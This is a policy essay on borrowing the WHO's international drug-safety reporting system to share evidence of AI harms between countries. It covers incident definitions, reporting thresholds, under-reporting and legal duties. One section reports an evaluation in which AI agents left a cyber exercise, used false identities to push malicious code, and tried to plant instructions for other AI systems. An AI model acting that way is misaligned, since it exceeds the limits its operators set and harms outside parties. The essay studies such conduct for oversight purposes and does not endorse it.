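# Shared drug-safety databases as a model for sharing AI harm evidence between countries

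## The medicines programme and the gap it might fill for AI

Through the World Health Organization (WHO) Programme for International Drug Monitoring, national medicines authorities pool their reports of suspected side effects. The programme began in 1968, and its database, VigiBase, holds more than 40 million reports. This work is called pharmacovigilance, which in practice means watching for harm once a product is in use. WHO defines it in *Regulation and Prequalification* as the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of adverse effects and other problems with medicines and vaccines.

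Artificial intelligence (AI) has no close equivalent to the medicines programme. Some governments have institutes that test advanced AI models before release, and other governments depend on those institutes' findings. Countries have no settled way to tell each other about harm that appears after release. Several groups of researchers have proposed AI reporting systems modelled on those for medicines, mostly for a single country or sector. Whether the international part of the medicines system would also work for AI is a separate question.

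### What trials miss

Before a medicine goes on sale, its maker tests it in clinical trials, which include mainly as many patients as are needed to show that it works. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) covers 200 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. The median number of people who had taken each medicine before approval was 1,708 for ordinary medicines and 438 for medicines against rare diseases.

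Even if none of 1,708 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 570, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, roughly 1,750 of every million people who took the medicine would be harmed. This limit comes from the "rule of 3", which puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/*n* when none of *n* patients has suffered the harm. If the harm affects each patient independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* patients escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a *p* close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule as a regulatory requirement for harms that no trial has shown. The rule also gives the number of patients a trial would need. For a fatal blood disorder that affects 1 patient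 in 5,000, WHO, in *The Importance of Pharmacovigilance* (2002), puts that number at 15,000.

That example assumes that the disorder never occurs without the drug. Increases in common illnesses are much harder to detect. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a trial needs 23,511 people in each arm to detect a doubling of a 1-in-1,000 risk. They give the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes medicine. About 36 of every 10,000 patients in the comparison groups had heart attacks, and a 2007 analysis that combined existing trials estimated that the medicine raised the odds by 43%. A single trial would have needed about 60,000 patients to show that increase. European regulators later suspended the medicine, and their American counterparts restricted its use.

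Slow harms go undetected because few patients are observed for long. The international guideline for medicines that people take for years recommends 1,000 to 1,500 patients in total, of whom only 100 need a full year of treatment. Even if none of those 100 patients experiences a particular harm, it could still affect 3% of people who take the medicine for a year. About four in five of the 84 long-term medicines in the European count met the guideline, but 49 of the 84 had been taken for a year by fewer than 1,000 people.

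Trials usually leave out pregnant women, children, the elderly and patients on several medicines at once, according to *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs (Can We Have Both?)*. Larger trials would not fill this gap, because a trial that excludes pregnant women provides no evidence about the medicine's effects in pregnancy, however large it is. Trials also observe the medicine under good conditions, which excludes misuse, forgotten doses and other everyday errors. The same article reports that about 10% of marketed drugs, in both Europe and the United States, later turn out to have serious adverse reactions.

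### From thalidomide to a shared database

The programme's history starts with thalidomide, which doctors widely prescribed for morning sickness around 1960. Many thousands of children were born with deformities before the cause became clear in 1961. In 1963 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted resolution 16.36. According to WHO's *Networks* page, the resolution called for "a systematic collection of information on serious adverse drug reactions", especially after medicines had gone on sale.

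WHO opened a pilot project in 1968 with ten countries. All ten already had national monitoring systems, as Edwards and Olsson (2002) point out in *WHO Programme*, and the aim was to make rare reactions that trials had not revealed easier to find. The pool therefore linked existing bodies and did not have to create them, which is relevant to AI. The pilot ran for three years before WHO made the programme permanent, according to New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe (2018). In 1978 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a Swedish non-profit foundation, took over the programme's daily running.

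The main case for pooling is again that one country may have too few reports to detect a rare harm. If a harm affects 1 user in 50,000, a country with 100,000 users will have two cases on average. If doctors report one case in ten, the authority will most likely receive no report at all, and if it does receive one, it will have nothing to compare it with. Fifty such countries together can expect ten reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre says in *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* that the programme exists to alert countries to patterns that their local data might not reveal.

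National centres, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) and WHO's headquarters in Geneva share the work. In each member country, the health ministry or another authority sets up a national centre. The centre collects case reports (in full, "individual case safety reports"), each a structured record of one suspected harm to one patient, and sends them to UMC. UMC maintains the database, supplies software and training, and helps to look for new risks. WHO's headquarters manages policy, under an agreement with the Swedish government that UMC describes in *Joining the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring (PIDM)* (2021). Each country makes its own decisions about a medicine. According to WHO, the national centres act on the strengthened evidence and alert prescribers, manufacturers and the public.

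Members must send the programme their raw case reports. In *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) asks for these at least every quarter, in a form compatible with E2B, the international standard for transmitting case reports electronically. In return, members can search VigiBase, use UMC's tools for managing and analysing reports, and get early, informal notice of possible problems. A centre that has just received its first report of an unfamiliar reaction, for example, can search for similar ones. Sharing conclusions, such as a risk a member has identified or a label change it has ordered, is optional.

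Belize shows what joining involves for a small state. An applicant must have a national centre and be able to submit a certain number of good-quality reports, as the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional arm, explains in *Uppsala pharmacovigilance program membership*. Belize became an associate member in 2020 and a full member only in 2026. PAHO, in *Belize Achieves Full Membership in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* (2026), names better data exchange with VigiBase as a key factor, alongside years of training and work on the country's own regulator. Belize gains access to international analyses that it could hardly produce alone. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted a further resolution, WHA79.11, asking member states to strengthen their national systems.

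The programme had 67 member countries in 2002. The St Vincent and the Grenadines Ministry of Health gives 178 members for 1 November 2023, of which 156 were full members, and UMC's current pages give "more than 170", covering about 99% of the world's population. Fewer countries have sent reports. *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database, puts the number at over 160 at the end of 2024. Membership therefore does not show that a country sends reports, or that it sends many.

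The number of reports has grown from nearly 3 million in 2002 to about 36 million in January 2023 and over 40 million on 31 December 2024, with about 80% concerning medicines and 20% vaccines. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, count about 42.4 million on 31 December 2025, while UMC researchers Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, in *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, give 44 million for January 2026. The database has recently taken in under 3 million reports a year, so a few weeks of new reports cannot explain the difference. Presumably the two teams counted differently. Countries also continue to run their own databases, and around 11 million reports are in both VigiBase and the US Food and Drug Administration's database.

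Each of these reports records a suspicion that a medicine caused harm, without proving it, and analysts have to work out which suspicions deserve attention. One common method, disproportionality analysis, compares how often a product and a harm appear together with how often the rest of the database would predict. A pair that appears more often than expected is a statistical flag, raised before anyone has read the cases. A signal is information that people have reviewed and that suggests a new possible causal link, or a new aspect of a known one, worth investigating. Even a signal does not give the rate of the harm, because calculating a rate requires the exposure, meaning how many people used the product or how much they used it, and case reports do not contain it.

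### The state that relies on another country's test

The closest AI equivalent to a drug trial before approval is a test by an evaluating institute, a public body that examines a model before its release, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A relying state bases its own decisions about a model on a test by another country's institute. The companies that matter to a relying state are the developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which puts a system based on the model into use, for instance in a bank or a clinic.

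A state that relies on foreign AI tests has one advantage over a state that relies on foreign drug trials, which is that AI tests are easier to repeat. An institute can put a question to a model ten thousand times. If the model never fails, the rule of 3 limits the failure rate to 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300 failures a day across a million daily uses. However many times the test is repeated, the rule holds only if the test cases resemble the cases that arise in use. For example, testing a model with ten thousand questions in English about computer viruses places no limit on its error rate for questions in another language about crop loans.

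How far test results apply in other settings is partly an empirical question, and some properties of a model surely do carry over. But *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) argues that many risks of advanced models depend heavily on context and may become apparent only after deployment. It also cites evidence that companies adapting a general-purpose model can unintentionally weaken its safety features or degrade its performance. A state that relies on another's tests may therefore have a sound result for a system that differs from the one its citizens use. The test may also not cover local institutions, such as how a court registers a claim or which clinic is open at night.

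The other half of the gap concerns the period after release, when AI has no counterpart to the quarterly obligation that members of the medicines programme accept. Unless a relying state's own law requires it, neither the developer nor the institute that ran the test has to tell that state what has gone wrong since release. A domestic law can bind deployers on the state's territory, but this yields only domestic cases. Gailmard and colleagues list developers' superior knowledge among the main obstacles to regulation in the United States, which is home to many of the largest developers. A government with no developer in its jurisdiction is at an even greater disadvantage.

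In an invented case, an institute abroad tests a new model in English, mainly for whether it helps with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and finds the safeguards adequate. After reading the result, a small country's health ministry lets a local company use the model to build a triage assistant for rural clinics. Patients there describe chest pain with a word that also means indigestion. The assistant interprets it as indigestion, and over four months it sends home five people who are having heart attacks, each from a different clinic. The institute's test was accurate but did not cover this fault. The company eventually notices, adds the word to the assistant's instructions and emails the developer. Across the border, where people speak the same language, another company runs its own assistant on the same model, and nobody there hears about the fault.

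If a medicine had been involved, each clinic could have filed a case report, and the neighbouring country's national centre could have found all five in VigiBase. What happened in the clinics were AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. If a nurse had overruled the assistant in time, the event would have been a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident, but knowing about it would have been just as useful to the neighbouring country.

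### Who has proposed copying the medicines system

The borrowing from drug monitoring began in health care, where Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for pharmacovigilance applied to the adverse effects of medical algorithms. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* gives the current definition as organised methods for monitoring AI-driven health care for effectiveness and equity. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran et al., 2024) sets out five features of drug monitoring that could suit AI. One is evaluation after approval, using observational data from a larger and more representative population than any trial offers.

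The paper also answers the objection that a drug and an algorithm are too different to compare. AI models are notoriously opaque, but so are some medicines. Nobody fully understands how certain widely prescribed drugs work, and for others the first explanation proved wrong. This answer seems right, because people can record and compare harms without knowing how they come about. It is a weaker answer to the worry that a developer can change a model overnight and keep its name, whereas a tablet has a stable composition. The paper's stated aim is a better response to incidents in health care "but also beyond". This aim concerns methods of monitoring and leaves open which governments would see the results.

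Gailmard and colleagues work with AI in general and with the machinery of government. They propose a system of adverse event reporting, in which an agency, or a body working with one, collects specified information about harmful events from those who must or may report them. Anyone designing such a system has to settle six things:

- which events people report
- what they say about each event, and how
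- who must or may report
- by when
- who receives the information and what they do with it
- what penalties and protections apply

The paper recommends starting with mandatory reports of a narrow class of very severe events and leaving milder harms to voluntary reporting. A broad or vague duty invites superficial compliance or gives the agency too many poor reports to handle. Money is another reason, since licensing and audits need staff and equipment in advance, while a reporting system relies on others to come forward. The paper makes its case for the United States, where in 2025 Congress had yet to pass a bill that included such a system. Its discussion of who receives the information leaves room for foreign authorities, but it presents the problem as American regulators' lack of knowledge.

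*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested in 2024, reaches similar conclusions. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues favour mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users, with criteria that start narrow and are regularly revised. They want reports to reach the agencies with authority over the field concerned, and suggest that those agencies might share anonymised findings with other companies. They acknowledge that compliance is low even with some mandatory schemes, and that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports in the United States is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. The agreement between the two documents is somewhat weaker evidence because Gailmard, Spence and their co-author Daniel Ho all contributed to the California report.

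Bommasani and colleagues list enforcement and other agencies, industry, companies further up and down the supply chain, and the public as possible recipients, but not foreign authorities. One of their suggestions would even work against a relying state. To encourage testing before release, they raise the possibility of exempting a developer from the mandatory reports if it tests sufficiently and publishes a summary. That may be a fair bargain for a regulator who can question the developer directly. But a relying state already has the test summary and lacks the reports, which an exempt developer would not have to write.

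So the proposals more or less borrow the national centre but leave out the shared pool, a common store of case reports from several countries that every contributing authority can open. The closest equivalent in the California report is the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It covers the whole world, but it finds incidents by running a machine-learning model over news coverage, and Bommasani and colleagues note that it depends mostly on what the press has reported. The five patients in the invented clinics might not appear in it unless a journalist wrote about them.

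## Deciding what counts as a reportable case

A shared database needs a rule for what may enter it. For medicines, a valid case report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body in which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common technical standards, sets these minimum criteria in E2D, its guideline on safety reports after approval.

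A patient counts as "identifiable" if the report gives just an age, a sex or a set of initials, because the centre only has to know that a real person is involved and to recognise the case if a second report of it arrives. A report that "a few patients felt dizzy" does not qualify until someone supplies at least one such detail about each of them.

For a case to be reportable, the drug need only be suspected of causing the event. If a doctor or patient reports an event unprompted, regulators treat the report itself as a sign of suspicion, even if the reporter writes that the cause is unknown.

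ICH also defines which cases are serious, so that centres and companies can deal with those first. A reaction is serious if it:

- causes death
- puts the patient's life in danger
- leads to a hospital stay or prolongs one
- causes lasting or significant disability
- is a birth defect
- is medically important in some other way, for example because the patient needed treatment to prevent one of the outcomes above

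These criteria depend on a reaction's outcome, not on how intense it felt. A blinding headache that passes in an hour is not serious, while a barely noticeable irregular heartbeat is serious if it puts the patient in hospital. A reaction counts as a danger to life only if the patient could have died at the time, not if it might have killed them had it been worse. Near misses are mostly left out of shared drug-safety data for a similar reason. Under European guidance, companies should not submit a medication error as a case report if it caused no reaction, although they should record it and consider it in their periodic safety reviews. A state that wants to collect reports of AI near misses will therefore need a different model.

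The threshold for reporting is low because the person who first sees a new reaction can rarely prove that the drug caused it. A doctor has one patient and no comparison group. If doctors had to be sure of the cause before reporting, they would mostly report reactions already on the label.

Accepting reports based on suspicion brings in many events that the medicine did not cause. Suppose a million people over 65 receive a flu vaccine, and 1 in 200 people of that age has a heart attack in any given year. Even if the vaccine has no effect on the heart, about 96 of them will have a heart attack in the following week (1,000,000 ÷ 200 ÷ 52). Each of those heart attacks could lead to a valid report of a serious case. The medicines system accepts this because analysts can later discard a false suspicion but cannot recover a report that nobody sent. This approach only works if there are analysts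 to review the reports. It would probably work less well for a popular AI assistant, since many people consult one because they are already ill, and what happens to them afterwards may have nothing to do with its advice.

### What the AI definitions require

Official definitions of an AI incident are stricter than the medicines rule about cause, and they disagree about harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main ones. The OECD's definition covers an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be:

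- injury or damage to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment

The OECD sets no minimum severity, but the harm must have happened. It calls events that could plausibly lead to harm "hazards" instead, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains.

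The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a narrower version of the same list. Harm to health counts only if it is serious or fatal, and disruption of infrastructure only if it is both serious and irreversible. The rights clause covers only breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment must be serious, and harm to communities is not included. The Act's definition also uses "an AI system" in place of the OECD's "one or more AI systems".

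The Act also requires more than suspicion. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A company that fears a lawsuit therefore has an incentive to conclude that a link is not yet reasonably likely.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, has the term "critical safety incident", with four alternatives. Three require actual harm:

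- death or injury after someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- death or injury from loss of control over a model

The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception does not have to cause harm, but it does not count if it occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at death or serious injury of 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage.

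The newest definition, which is voluntary, comes from three American agencies: NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, which gathers intelligence; and CISA, which helps to protect civilian networks and infrastructure from cyberattacks. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) describes a "control incident" among "super intelligence" agents, the Trump administration's term for AI systems that act on their own towards a goal. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits their operator set, explicitly or implicitly, on the task or for human oversight. The actions may occur in development, evaluation or use, and need not affect any outside party. If an attacker directed the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it read, the agencies regard the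 action as instructed, so the definition excludes it.

NIST, NSA and CISA thus classify an event by what the agent did, whereas the OECD and the EU classify it by its effect. An assistant that recommends a lethal dose while working as its operator intended has not caused a control incident under the first approach. NIST may fill this gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

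The AI Incident Database, a public collection run outside government, uses the wording closest to the medicines rule. It accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The word "alleged" allows reports to be accepted without proof, as "suspected" does for medicines.

| Definition | Must harm have happened? | Are near misses included? | Do events during testing count? |
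|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines case report | Yes, but suspicion of the cause is enough | No | Clinical trials have separate rules |
| OECD "AI incident" | Yes, of any severity | No, a separate term covers them | Yes, if harm results |
| EU "serious incident" | Yes, and usually serious harm | No | Before a system goes on the market, only in real-world testing |
| California and New York "critical safety incident" | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Only that deception | Yes, but not deception that the test was meant to provoke |
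| NIST, NSA and CISA "control incident" | No | No, a separate definition covers them | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | No, an allegation is enough | Yes | The definition is silent |

"Near miss" has two meanings. It usually means an event that almost caused harm, but NIST, NSA and CISA use it for an event that almost became a control incident. Under their definition, an agent that breaks out of its task has had an incident, not a near miss, even if it harms nobody. Two countries could therefore exchange counts of near misses that measure different things. The American agencies do want near misses reported. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists voluntarily sharing them with government among the practices.

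Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries use near-miss reporting to help detect danger, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Users of a popular assistant catch wrong answers so often that a shared database would be overwhelmed if it accepted them all. A narrower condition might work, such as admitting a near miss only if the likely outcome would have met the criteria for a serious case and a person or luck prevented it.

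### A trial of the definitions

A July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much the definitions differ. Over four days, AISI ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven advanced models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real targets on the live internet, for a total of 19 such actions, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to add malicious code to a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate of 10 in 122 does not estimate how often commercial products misbehave.

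The runs fit the definition of a control incident well. Nobody had told the agents to leave the exercise, and the definition includes evaluations. (NIST, NSA and CISA published it in October, after these runs and several similar episodes at AI companies.)

Under the OECD's definition, the runs count as an incident if their effects amounted to harm, and otherwise as a hazard. Business Standard reports that some of the actions had a limited real-world effect, while Eurasia Review says that investigators found no resulting harm. Both may be right. Nothing in the published accounts comes near the EU's threshold. California's clause on deception doesn't apply because it covers a model that deceives its developer, and these agents deceived outsiders.

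So a relying state that collected only "serious incidents" or "critical safety incidents" would have had no record of the runs, even though it depends on this kind of test. It would have learned of them because AISI chose to publish. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

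The American definition also has a gap, which the same runs illustrate. One agent tried to plant instructions that other AI systems might read and obey. If a second system had obeyed them, its actions would have counted as instructed, so they would not have been a control incident for that system. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects to this exclusion because firms that deploy agents may suffer such attacks. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the objection because it sells protection against these attacks, but the objection holds for a shared pool. Victims can see what an agent did but usually cannot tell whether someone instructed it to do so. A pool should therefore accept their reports and let investigators determine whether the agent was instructed.

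### One fault, many users

AISI calls the July episode "our incident", but it could also be counted as 10 runs or 19 actions. The industry's totals are uncertain for the same reason. The Mitiga executive estimates that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, and gives a personal tally of probably more than 80.

In drug-safety reporting, each case report covers one patient. If a contaminated batch injures 300 people, the shared database should receive 300 reports, and analysts discover the batch from the cluster. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice of what to count for AI as an open problem. They ask whether repeated occurrences of one failure are one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many people or many separate deployments.

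Suppose a fault causes one model to give 5,000 people the same wrong answer. If the shared database holds one record, the fault looks no bigger than one that affected a single person. If it holds 5,000, one error in a popular product may outnumber all the other records, and the total will mostly reflect how many people use the product. The count can also have legal effects. SB 53 ties catastrophic risk to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from "a single incident". For the kinds of conduct the law lists, 60 serious injuries in 60 households could meet that threshold if they count as one incident, but not if they count as 60.

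The medicines unit seems the better starting point, because analysts can group separate reports later but cannot split a combined record if nobody wrote down the individual details. However, a developer may search its logs and find the same error in about 5,000 conversations without knowing who, if anyone, was harmed. This finding would not qualify under the medicines rule, since no patient is identifiable, but for AI it may be the best evidence available. The pool could also accept such findings as group reports, with an estimated number of conversations, and keep them separate from individual cases so that nobody adds the two together.

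Harm can also come from several systems interacting. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidelines for Article 73, as they stood in January, for assuming that one system causes each incident in a single occurrence. It gives the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without any agreement between the sellers. Another example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems triggered one another and share prices collapsed within minutes. In neither case would it be easy to say which system was at fault.

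Drug-safety reporting offers a partial solution. Patients often take several drugs, and the E2B format lets a reporter list them all and mark each as suspected, interacting or just taken at the same time. The reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues similarly lets a reporter describe several systems and label each as the main contributor or another contributor. This would work for two assistants that pass a wrong figure between them, but it would help little with the fuel prices, because no driver could identify a specific harm on a specific day. Case reports are poorly suited to harm spread thinly over a whole market, and a state would need price data or other statistics to detect it.

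### A minimum AI case report

More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and their recommendations included common formats for reports, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The template by Sidhu and colleagues is a good base for such a format. It distinguishes initial, follow-up and final reports, and it lets reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Reporters are also asked to describe what the system did before they speculate about why.

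The template is too demanding as a minimum, though. It stars 17 fields, presumably to make them compulsory, and one of them is the model version, which a nurse or parent will hardly ever know. Medicines centres would lose most of their reports if they insisted on 17 facts. The template also has no field for the country or the language in which the harm occurred, and a relying state needs both to judge whether the foreign test covered the situation.

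The shorter form below keeps four compulsory fields, adapted from the medicines rule, and makes everything else optional. The example case is invented. An institute abroad tested Model M in English and French and found its medical answers reliable. Country A relies on that result. A pharmacy chain in Country A builds an advice assistant on Model M and offers it in the national language, Language L, which the institute did not test. A mother asks how much paracetamol syrup to give her two-year-old daughter, who weighs 12 kg. The assistant recommends 30 ml every six hours. The correct single dose is 7.5 ml (180 mg, or 15 mg per kg), and 30 ml is the most the girl should have in a day. After three doses the girl is vomiting, and a hospital admits her. The hospital's pharmacist reads the conversation on the mother's phone and files a report.

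| Field | Compulsory? | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person or party | Yes | Girl, aged 2, 12 kg |
| Reporter | Yes | Hospital pharmacist; the national centre holds the contact details |
| Suspected system | Yes | The pharmacy chain's advice assistant, mobile app |
| Suspected harm | Yes | Paracetamol overdose after the mother followed the assistant's advice |
| Type of report | No | Initial; the centre assigns the number A-0001 |
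| Dates | No | Advice given 3 March 2027 (known); harm detected 4 March (known); report sent 5 March |
| Country and language | No | Country A; Language L |
| Seriousness | No | Serious: hospital admission |
| Outcome so far | No | In hospital, under treatment |
| What the system did | No | Recommended 30 ml of syrup (24 mg per ml) every six hours for a child of 12 kg |
| Underlying model and version | No | Model M, according to the app's information page; version unknown |
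| Intended and actual use | No | Intended for general questions about pharmacy products; the mother asked for a child's dose |
| Other systems involved | No | None known |
| Number of people affected | No | One known; others unknown |
| Suspected contributing factors | No | Unknown; the reporter notes that the answer equals the maximum for a whole day |
| Evidence kept | No | Screenshots of the full conversation |

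This case is an AI incident under the OECD's definition. It would probably also meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, though a duty to report would depend on whether the Act classes a pharmacy's advice assistant as high-risk. It is neither a critical safety incident nor a control incident. If the pharmacist had corrected the dose before the mother opened the bottle, the case would not have met the OECD or EU definition either.

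The pharmacist might also report the overdose to Country A's medicines centre, which could pass the report on to VigiBase. The report would list paracetamol as the suspected product, although nothing was wrong with the drug, and would mention the assistant only in the free-text account, if at all. An analyst who searched the database for harm involving Model M would be unlikely to find the girl's case.

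## Getting reports in, and getting them to the country affected

The hospital pharmacist in the invented paracetamol case chose to file a report. Most reports about medicines likewise start with a doctor, pharmacist, nurse or patient who suspects a side effect. Reporting is voluntary for clinicians in the United Kingdom and, except for certain events after vaccination, in the United States. French law requires doctors and pharmacists to report, and since December 2019 Canadian hospitals have had to report serious reactions within 30 days. Reporting is voluntary for patients in all four countries.

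EU law requires a manufacturer to report a serious suspected reaction within 15 calendar days of learning of it. American law sets the same deadline for serious reactions that the label does not already mention. The 15 days start on the day the company has the four minimum facts (a patient, a reporter, a product and a reaction), whether or not it has investigated. Anything it learns later goes into a follow-up report.

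These company duties also cover cases abroad. If a patient in Brazil dies of a suspected new reaction to a medicine that its maker also sells in Europe and the United States, the company has to tell the European and American authorities too. A regulator can therefore learn of a foreign case even if the other country's national centre is slow to send it to VigiBase.

### How many reactions go unreported

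Most side effects are never reported. Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had tried to measure how many reactions go unreported. Each study compared the reactions researchers found through intensive data collection with those reported to a local, regional or national system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

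Serious reactions were somewhat more likely to be reported, though not in every setting. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was still 95% for the more serious ones. Across 19 studies that each looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

If clinics reported AI harm at the median rate for medicines, each case would have a 6% chance of being reported. The five heart attacks that the hypothetical triage assistant missed would probably have produced no report, because the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 49 cases.

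The median cannot be used to estimate the true number of cases from the number of reports. Reporting rates of 2% and 18% both fall within the middle half of the studies, so 60 reports could represent about 330 cases or 3,000.

*Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras, 2009) reviewed 45 studies of why health professionals do not report adverse reactions. The most common reason, found in 95% of the studies, was the belief that only severe reactions need reporting. Lack of time or interest appeared in 77%, and fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion in 72%. In 47% of the studies, some professionals believed that only safe drugs reach the market. Clinic staff who know that a foreign institute has tested their AI model could easily make the same mistake and assume the model is safe.

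Training can increase reporting, at least for a while. *An Educational Intervention to Improve Physician Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Figueiras and colleagues, 2006) describes a randomised trial among doctors in northern Portugal. The researchers visited one group of doctors at work and addressed their reasons for not reporting. That group then reported about ten times as many reactions as the control group, although the confidence interval ran from roughly 4 to 28 times. The effect was largest in the first four months and then weakened. Small rewards may also help. Bäckström and Mjörndal (2006) offered Swedish health professionals lottery tickets for reports, and reports rose by 59% on the year before.

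Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, but researchers could produce one with the method used in the medicines studies. They could follow up everyone who used an AI triage assistant at a sample of clinics, count the harms, and check how many were reported to the national centre. Without such a study, a country with few AI reports cannot tell whether it has little harm or poor reporting.

### Who has to report an AI incident, and to whom

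*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an AI incident as potential reporters. Legal duties to report fall mostly on companies and differ in scope, recipient and deadline.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | By when | Does a foreign authority hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider: serious incidents | Authority of the member state where the incident happened | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Other EU states may, through EU channels; states outside the EU have no right to notice |
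| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (since August 2025) | Developer: serious incidents and possible remedies | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As above |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developer: critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | No duty to tell one |
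| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer: critical safety incidents | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | No duty to tell one |
| US Super Intelligence Force statement (9 October 2026) | AI companies: incidents involving their models | No single recipient named | "Immediately" | The statement mentions none |
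| Australia's planned duty | AI companies: breaches and other harm caused by AI | The Australian government | Not yet set | Nothing announced |

The EU's two duties fall on different companies. The duty for high-risk systems falls on the "provider", the company that markets the finished system under its own name. If the pharmacy chain's assistant were high-risk and in the EU, the chain, not the developer of Model M, would probably have to report the girl's overdose. The duty for general-purpose models falls on the developer, but only if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

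The reporting duty for high-risk systems has little practical effect yet, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the high-risk rules have been postponed. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The postponement does not affect the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

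None of these rules requires anyone to tell a non-EU country about harm on its territory. The EU's rule for general-purpose models comes closest to the cross-border duty in medicines, because it is not explicitly limited to incidents in the EU. The AI Office could therefore learn about a fault that had harmed people only in Country A. The Act allows, but does not require, European authorities to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with them. California's law lets state officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

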